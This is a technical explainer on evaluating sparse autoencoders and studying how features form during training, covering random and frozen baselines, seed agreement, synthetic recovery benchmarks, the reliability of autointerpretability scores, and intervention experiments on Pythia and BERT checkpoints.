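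The interpretability score is the accuracy of a latent's description on the detection test. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a property such as sentiment. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. Here are three of the measures for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
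|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The abstract's probing figure comes from the frozen decoder baseline, and its editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder baseline. Each figure is the best of three attempts, which favours the baselines. The two fully frozen baselines are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

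### RAVEL and the score for doing nothing

The editing score comes from *RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). It tests whether an intervention can change one fact about something and leave the others alone. Given "Paris is in the country of", an edit that carries over the right part of the activation for Tokyo should make the model answer "Japan". After the same edit, the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. "Cause" is the share of cases in which the target fact changes as intended, "Iso" is the share in which the other facts stay the same, and the score is their average:

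score = ½ (Cause + Iso)

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of about 1, because the benchmark generally uses only questions that the model answers correctly. Such an edit therefore scores about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs for Llama-3-8B confirms this, since it scored 0.485 for editing despite explaining none of the variance and probing at chance.

At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. These close scores are weak evidence about frozen SAEs, because even the trained SAEs barely beat 0.5, the score for doing nothing. Only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B provides a useful comparison. There, the trained SAE in the table beat that baseline by 0.22, the frozen encoder by 0.14 and the frozen decoder by 0.05.

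The editing test also has its own trained component, which for SAEs is a mask that selects which latents to carry over from Tokyo to Paris (*SAEBench*, 2025). Some of the score may come from the mask selecting well among many mediocre latents. A control task in the style of CausalGym, with arbitrary answers in place of "Japan", could measure how much.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

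The soft-frozen version is the only baseline that equals the trained SAE at editing, and it also comes close on interpretability, with 0.88 against 0.90. How random is it? A direction of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

v = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is a direction of length one at right angles to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. If u points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the learned part is almost 30 times what chance would provide.

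Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a soft-frozen decoder containing any particular feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if a decoder contains a feature only when some latent's random start has a cosine of 0.8 or more with that feature. But an SAE can approximate a feature without such a match. Suppose four equally active latents have unrelated starting points but share the same learned direction u. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with u, because the learned parts add up more than the random parts do.

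The study also raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which shrank the learned part to 0.31 and lowered the editing score only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports the view that the score is not very sensitive to the directions, but freezing them completely lowers it to about 0.56. The small amount of freedom left at 0.95 therefore matters more to the score than all the freedom beyond it.

The other two scores, which measure a latent's label and its usefulness to a probe, depend on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have an encoder that learns freely, so their good scores show that readable labels do not require learned decoder directions, but not that labels appear without learning. The version with a frozen encoder tests that, and it did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents having interpretability scores above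 0.7. Even its random directions are applied to the activations of a trained model, as were the random directions in BERT that produced readable patterns.

An SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.69 in sparse probing, against 0.72 for a trained one, so a good probing score is no evidence that the directions are right. The study suggests that the random SAE scored well partly because it has tens of thousands of latents, some of which will correlate with any given concept.

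Korznikov and colleagues tested each gap with three seeds per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the nonsignificant comparisons may have missed real differences. The researchers describe their work as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They hypothesize that the encoder learns to select from a random dictionary. They did not test related methods such as transcoders. They advise anyone who proposes a new SAE to train all three baselines on the same data and to read the gap on each measure separately instead of looking for a single pass or fail.

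### Agreement between SAE seeds

Another way to see what an SAE contributes is to train it again with different random starting weights, keeping the model, the text and the order of the text the same. Any difference between the dictionaries then comes from the SAE.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another so as to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart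 in any of the others.

Chance can't explain the matches, because among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given latent would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Scores without a threshold still need to be compared with a baseline of random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an SAE trained with limited compute can seem from its reconstructions to have finished learning, even though its directions agree across seeds hardly better than those of random dictionaries.

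Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for detection. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to word fragments. A researcher with only the second SAE could have wrongly concluded that the model does not represent such citations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. About 8 per cent were still unstable after training on up to 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE with a similar number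 of active latents had 81 per cent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Greater stability alone therefore does not make one SAE better than another.

The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as explanations of stable ones.

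Together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe such a plane about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

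A latent that fails to reappear may still describe the activations correctly. But a researcher can't claim that it is one of the model's own units, since another seed would have divided the same region differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Agreement between SAEs is also limited evidence, because SAEs with the same architecture, objective and text collection can produce the same artefacts. But agreement did distinguish a trained network from a random one, which labels had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many latents still had high detection scores. They used only one random network, so the size of the gap may differ with other random networks.

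Agreement between SAEs is also misleading if they start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, and they suspect this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE's directions were still close to their starting points after a tenth of its training. If two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the same starting direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine similarity with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is almost enough to count as a match.

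## Checking that the score measures what it should

An SAE's latents may reappear across seeds and have readable labels without matching the features that the network represents. For a real network, nobody has a list of those features to check against. A researcher can use artificial data as a positive control by choosing the features, mixing them into activations, training an SAE on those activations and counting how many of the features it recovers.

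### Recovering features that the researcher chose

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test alongside its experiments with frozen SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. They built each activation by adding up the directions of its active features, of which there were 20 on average, each multiplied by a strength that was typically close to 1. In the simpler version, all features were equally frequent. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, as they do in practice, with the most common features active in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million.

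The experiment used four types of SAE. TopK keeps exactly the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. All four had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the data exactly, whereas nobody knows the right settings for a real model.

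The measure of reconstruction was

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is R² applied to reconstructions. The measure of recovery was the cosine between each true feature and the closest latent direction.

When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. On the long-tailed data, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

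TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the features were recoverable, so the other three types failed at a possible task. We can't assume the same for the long tail, where a feature that is active three times in a million samples may be too rare for any method to learn from a realistic amount of data.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They think this advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, because a fully trained TopK SAE did not clearly outperform its frozen versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

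### Why good reconstruction does not imply recovery

In the long-tailed data, rare features hardly affect the reconstruction error. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for more than 98 per cent. An SAE that omits the rarer half of the features therefore loses less than 2 per cent of the variance.

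Rarity can't explain the failures when all features are equally frequent. Even then, a large dictionary can approximate an activation without containing any of its true components. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all unrelated to the features, the one closest to a given activation will have a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.34², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time with what remains, leaves roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8 per cent. An encoder that selected latents this well would explain around nine tenths of the variance without a single correct direction. An ordinary SAE's encoder selects latents less well, but training has adjusted the SAE's directions to the data.

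### Correlated and hierarchical features

The features in this experiment were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and some topics tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes such relationships. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average.

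About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, so "golden retriever" never appears without "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would. To make features from different trees occur together, the generator draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A lower threshold makes a feature more frequent.

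Correlated features are another reason an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong latents. If two features are usually active together, one latent pointing between them can represent both. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the SAEs explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features.

The benchmark has two main measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosines between their directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for one feature, and is high only if the latent catches most occurrences of the feature and gives few false alarms. The highest F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs. Probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect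 them. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for real language models also have too few latents.

They also tested SAEs that use matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, as in the calculation above. These had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

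Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of SAE on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90 per cent of the variance, and the average cosine between true and learned features was 0.64. Matryoshka explained 77 per cent, with an average cosine of 0.31. Random directions would give a cosine of about 0.14. Matryoshka came last in this comparison, although it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so neither ranking reflects the SAE type alone.

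In that experiment, explained variance and recovery ranked the SAEs in the same order. Reconstruction can therefore sometimes rank SAEs correctly, but it can also rank them incorrectly, as it did with matching pursuit. Good reconstruction also does not mean that the latents match the features.

A synthetic test is more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. The features in these data are directions by construction, so an SAE that fails has failed under favourable conditions. Passing doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real network, where some features may not be directions and nobody knows how many there are or how they are correlated.

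### How pipeline choices move autointerpretability scores

Synthetic features have no meaning, so they can't be used to test a score that depends on written labels. A researcher can instead test whether the score stays the same when it should. As *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out, the usual scores make it hard to separate how interpretable a latent is from how good the explanation and the scoring are.

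The experiments by van der Ben and colleagues on four parts of the scoring pipeline show how large this problem is. They covered Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model, and used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a latent most strongly fit its description. The alternatives they compared were:

- the text collection (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
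- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most (five draws)
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

The table shows the percentage of the variance due to each source, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B, with three types of SAE for comparison.

| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
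|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of passages | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explaining model | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Type of SAE | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Some figures in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in the table. For example, the effect of the draw on simulation scores for Pythia-160M is 59 per cent in the text, as mentioned earlier, but 50 per cent in the table. In both versions, the type of SAE matters much less than the pipeline.

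The shares in each column add up to about 100 per cent, so they leave out the differences between latents. They also depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. Computer code differs from web text far more than GPT-4o mini differs from Gemini Flash, so the choice of text collection had more room to affect the scores. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because a latent for legal language should score higher on some texts than on others. But scores also differed between the two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

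The score should not depend on which passages are drawn, but on Pythia-160M the average simulation score was 0.52 with one draw and −0.12 with another. Each average covered about 240 latents, whose scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so independent errors would have moved the average by only about 0.02. The draw must therefore have shifted the scores of many latents in the same direction, and scoring more latents with the same draw would not have removed the shift.

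The variation in simulation scores seems to come from the passages used for scoring, because the explanations hardly changed. One latent received nearly identical explanations in all five draws and had a detection score of 0.65 each time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Average detection scores were much steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws. But this does not make the scores of individual latents reliable. The intraclass correlation,

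ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

compares the variance between latents with the variance of the same latent's score across repeated measurements. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if the differences between latents are only noise. Across draws, it was 0.18 for detection on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. A researcher could use such scores to compare the averages of two SAEs, but not to pick out the ten most interpretable latents.

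van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every kind of variation, including paraphrases. However, its average on Pythia-160M was only 0.53 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. If almost every latent scores close to chance, there is little real variation to measure. The result therefore counts against their version of the test and may not apply to versions that produce higher scores.

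### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from *SAEBench*, a widely used suite for comparing SAEs. Four of them were sparse probing, a variant of it called sae-probes that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, autointerpretability and RAVEL. The other two switch off selected latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a biased shortcut, such as using gender to predict profession. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
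- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether that probe suffers more than the others.

The first test was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two single scores has standard deviation s√2. With only five runs to estimate s, the difference has to exceed

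2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For autointerpretability s was 0.004, so two SAEs have to differ by at least 0.016. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, to about 2.3 s with three runs per SAE and 1.5 s with five. (The paper gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from its own formula.)

This small s does not contradict the results of van der Ben and colleagues. The benchmark averages over 1,000 latents, uses a score similar to detection, and keeps the same explaining model and text collection throughout.

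The second test compared the scores of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with the ground truth. Sparse probing with 16 latents ranked the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC did, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs should have learned. But it could not separate the better SAEs from one another. On the simplest tasks, almost all of them scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

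TPP scores had a correlation of about zero with SAE quality at the standard setting of ten latents. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features. Even on SCR with ten latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The third test followed SAEs for Gemma-2-2B through training. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP fell as training went on. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from training noise: the four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and five latents, and the combined RAVEL score. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed.

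In a further check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction.

| Evaluation | Smallest reliable difference between single scores | Effect of shuffling the decoder | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.008 | None | Report |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | None (tested with five latents) | Report |
| Autointerpretability | 0.016 | None | Report |
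| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.29 | Report |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.031 | Falls from 0.21 to about 0 | Avoid |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.039, more than the score itself (0.025) | Falls from 0.05 to about 0, within the noise | Avoid |

Three of the four evaluations that Chanin recommends do not depend on the decoder. They test when latents are active, so they cannot support a claim about the directions of latents. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents scored 0.69 for autointerpretability, against 0.79 for the real one, so the baseline for that score is about 0.7, not 0.5. A good autointerpretability score also does not show that the network learned anything, since Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores from random transformers.

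### A procedure for comparing scores

The following steps apply to any comparison of scores between two conditions, such as two SAEs or a trained network and its control.

1. Try the score on cases with known answers, such as a working SAE, the same SAE with a shuffled decoder and one with random weights. If the score does not separate the cases that the claim depends on, choose another.
2. Fix the explaining model, the scoring model, their versions and prompts, the text collection, and the number of passages and the rule for selecting them. All of these should be identical in both conditions.
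3. Repeat the whole scoring at least five times, with a new random draw of text each time. Use the same draw for both conditions, so that a shift that affects both of them equally cancels out.
4. Subtract one condition's score from the other's within each draw, and compare the average difference with its variation across draws.
5. If the claim concerns individual latents, check that they keep their places. van der Ben and colleagues suggest an ICC of at least 0.5, and an overlap between the top-ranked latents of at least twice what chance would give.
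6. If the claim concerns a way of training SAEs and not just two particular SAEs, train several of each with different seeds. Repeated scoring can't measure the variation between training runs.

Suppose a team reports that SAE A has a higher detection score than SAE B, with differences of 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.025 in five draws. The average difference is 0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.016. With five draws, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 × 0.016/√5, or about 0.02, on either side of the average, from −0.005 to 0.035. The interval includes zero, so the team has not shown that A is better, although A scored higher in four of the five draws.

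If more draws narrowed the interval until it excluded zero, the result would still apply only to one explaining model and one text collection. The team should then repeat the comparison with another model and another collection, and report whether A still does better.

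## Experimenting on training to find out how and why a feature forms

Comparing a trained model with randomised networks can show that training produced a feature, but not how. If a latent for French appears in the trained model and in none of its random copies, it may have formed in the first thousand training steps or the last thousand. The model may have had to learn something else first, and it may have learned French from novels or from a few thousand pages of travel advice.

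Researchers can study how and why a feature forms in three ways. The simplest, which gives the weakest evidence, is to run the same analysis on many checkpoints and see when the feature appears and what appears with it. They can get stronger evidence by moving part of the network, such as an attention head, from one checkpoint into another and measuring whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They can get the strongest evidence by changing the objective, the architecture or the data and training a model under the new conditions. Only this last method can test what a model needs in order to learn, but it also takes the most compute, because every condition requires its own training runs.

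### Leftovers of training in finished models

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argued for this kind of work in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. The title refers to the habit of explaining a network from its final state alone. She compares a trained network to an organism with an evolutionary history. Some of the network's structures may have lost a function they once had, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training that never had one. Both can look functional because people readily think of a purpose for a tidy pattern.

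Removing the structure to see whether the model gets worse can be misleading, as Saphra explains in a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Suppose a head forms early and the rest of the network adapts to it, so that the head adds 5 along some direction and a later layer subtracts 5. These cancel out. If a researcher removes only the head, the later layer still subtracts 5, which disrupts the model and makes the head look essential.

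Removing a structure from a trained model also can't show whether the model needed it earlier in training. Neurons that respond to a single class may be an example. Leavitt and Morcos controlled how selective neurons became during training and found that selectivity often made the network worse, as recounted in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). Later work found that networks need selective neurons only briefly, early in training.

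Saphra accepts that studying a finished model can support simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when a certain property is present, or that some information remains accessible. It is also the right approach for finding out how that model behaves now. For example, someone who wants to switch off a behaviour in a deployed model needs to know whether an intervention works, regardless of how the part it acts on developed.

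*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) limits its causal claims to interventions on one fixed model. It calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. These definitions do not address how or when the features formed.

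### Watching a feature across checkpoints

To follow a latent through training, a researcher has to recognise it in each checkpoint. Separate SAEs would not help much, since even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different dictionaries. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, instead used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads the activations of many checkpoints at once:

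f(x) = σ( Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc )

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here a^θ(x) is the activation at checkpoint θ. All checkpoints share one list of latents, f(x), but each has its own decoder. The training objective penalises long decoder directions, so a latent's direction shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the latent doesn't help reconstruct the activation. The direction's length at each checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

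Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some latents were present before training and gradually faded. Their early presence is expected, since random transformers also have readable latents. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents for continuing a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

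This order fits the theory that a model needs previous-token information before it can continue patterns. The same order could also appear if the two were unrelated and the simpler one took less time to learn. In a sample of 100 latents, those that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

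The directions of most latents also rotated by nearly 90 degrees at around step 1,000. A probe trained on the final model could therefore fail on an early checkpoint even if the property was readable there. Researchers who follow a property through training should train a new probe at each checkpoint.

Observing models during training can rule out some explanations for how they differ at the end. Saphra's essay in The Gradient describes how her team found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have contained slow learners that would have joined the other with more training, and the team could not have tested this from the final models alone. When they looked at several checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it over time, although some other models switched clusters.

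### Moving parts between checkpoints

If a new ability appears between two checkpoints, a researcher can give the earlier model one of the things that changed and see whether it gains the ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. In one test, the models had to finish repeating a string of numbers. This ability appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs, and never appeared in some runs of the smaller models.

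They then ran the last checkpoint without the ability, but replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. The earlier model computed everything else with its own weights. This recovered most of the increase in the probability of the right answer, so much of what the earlier model lacked was information about which tokens to attend to.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, so the result may be partly specific to that prompt. When they repeated the selection on other prompts in the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would, but the average Jaccard index was only 0.23.

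Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, kept selection and testing separate and used a different intervention for each part of their explanation. They studied the IOI task, in which the right answer is the name mentioned once (Anna), not the one mentioned twice (Tom). For a period early in training, Pythia models give the repeated name a higher probability than the right one. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name the higher probability on only 32 per cent of prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although its general prediction error was still falling. The dip also occurred in nine other training runs. It concerns only the relative probability of the two names, and on almost 99 per cent of prompts the model's most likely next token was neither of them.

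Dahiya and Blondin argue that the model learns to copy names before it learns to suppress a name that has already appeared twice. To test whether copying causes the dip, they used one set of prompts to select 21 of the model's 144 attention heads. On new prompts, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. An average over many names favours none of them, whereas output from a single sentence could have helped by bringing in another name. The replacement multiplied the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.2.

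The controls for the selected heads were 200 sets of heads from the same layers with similar attention and output. On a shared set of prompts, replacing the selected heads raised the log odds by 1.09, while replacing the matched sets changed it by between −0.02 and 0.06. In a separately trained model, the results were much closer, at 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best matched set.

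This result does not show whether the heads copy a specific name or favour whichever name is repeated. To find out, Dahiya and Blondin left a sentence with Tom in both places unchanged, but replaced the information that the selected heads read at the first mention with what they would have read there if the name had been Anna. The model's score for Tom fell by 2.0 and its score for Anna rose by 2.3, so the heads were carrying the identity of the name.

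The remaining test concerned the recovery. In the finished model, one head does much to lower the score of the repeated name. This head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention of the name at step 2,000, and 85 per cent at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and ran the model normally. This closed 35 per cent of the gap between the early and final preference in Pythia-160M, 68 per cent in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model.

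Transplanting any final weights into an early model might improve it, so they also transplanted a random group of eight other heads. This closed between −5 and 11 per cent of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by up to 16 left the model below chance, which rules out the possibility that the head was already doing its later job but too weakly.

The transplant shows that what this head learned is enough to repair much of the early model's preference, but it does not show why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin say that finding out would require changing the data or intervening in training, for instance by delaying copying to see whether suppression is delayed too. Their results also support Saphra's warning. By the end of training, the copying heads were no longer consistently harmful, and in one model they had become useful, so a study of that finished model alone would have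 found the opposite of their earlier role.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues, including Saphra, changed BERT's training objective. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "builds" and another "ugly" to "nests". Researchers had found that removing these heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others, and many thought this syntactic attention was the basis of BERT's grammar.

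Less direct evidence was mixed. When Chen and colleagues retrained BERT with three seeds, syntactic attention rose sharply about 20,000 steps into training, and grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. But among the 25 finished MultiBERTs, models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. The differences between those models may have been too small to matter, or syntactic attention and grammatical ability may have developed together without either causing the other.

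To find out, they added a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} γ(i, j)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary objective of predicting hidden words. D(i) contains the words that depend grammatically on word i, according to an automatic parser, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between words i and j in any head, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it.

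The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. Loss is the prediction error. GLUE is a set of language tasks for which the researchers trained the model further. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence, such as "these patients do respect themselves" over "these patients do respect himself". Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

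| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | GLUE | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither the rise in syntactic attention nor the jump in grammatical ability occurred. When they encouraged it, both happened earlier. Grammatical ability therefore followed syntactic attention even when the researchers changed its timing, which is much better evidence that one depends on the other than the original order of events.

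General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the lower grammar score. Encouraging syntactic attention raised the loss much more than suppressing it did, but did not lower the grammar score. This comparison is imperfect because extra syntactic attention may have improved grammar and hidden some of the damage.

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but their figures support a weaker claim. The model trained with syntactic attention suppressed kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. After 300,000 steps the gap in grammar scores had grown to 0.13 (0.62 against 0.75), but its size is quite uncertain, with three seeds per condition and a standard error of 0.05 on each average.

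Suppression throughout training also can't separate what a model needs for learning from what it uses afterwards, since the model never gets the chance to use syntactic attention freely. Chen and colleagues therefore also switched the penalty off at different times. Under suppression, the loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, apparently because the model had found an alternative strategy that relies more on distant context. The effect of lifting the penalty depended on whether this had happened yet:

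- When they lifted it well before step 6,000, syntactic attention developed earlier and more strongly than usual.
- When they lifted it during the drop, the model ended up worse on every measure than with any other timing.
- When they lifted it later, the usual sharp rise in syntactic attention did not return, although the model was free to develop it. The damage was smaller than in the models released during the drop.

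Models released later had less time to recover, so the team repeated the measurements 50,000 steps after each release and got similar results. Learning one strategy early can apparently keep a model from learning another later, which no analysis of the finished model would reveal.

Suppression for the first 3,000 steps seemed to produce a slightly better model than ordinary training. But Chen and colleagues chose that duration because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which biased the comparison in its favour. By 300,000 steps the two losses were equal.

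### Supplying the attention pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text. To test whether finding the right pattern is what holds learning back, Baherwani and colleagues turned to artificial tasks in which they knew the pattern. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, according to the rule

y = Ax mod 2

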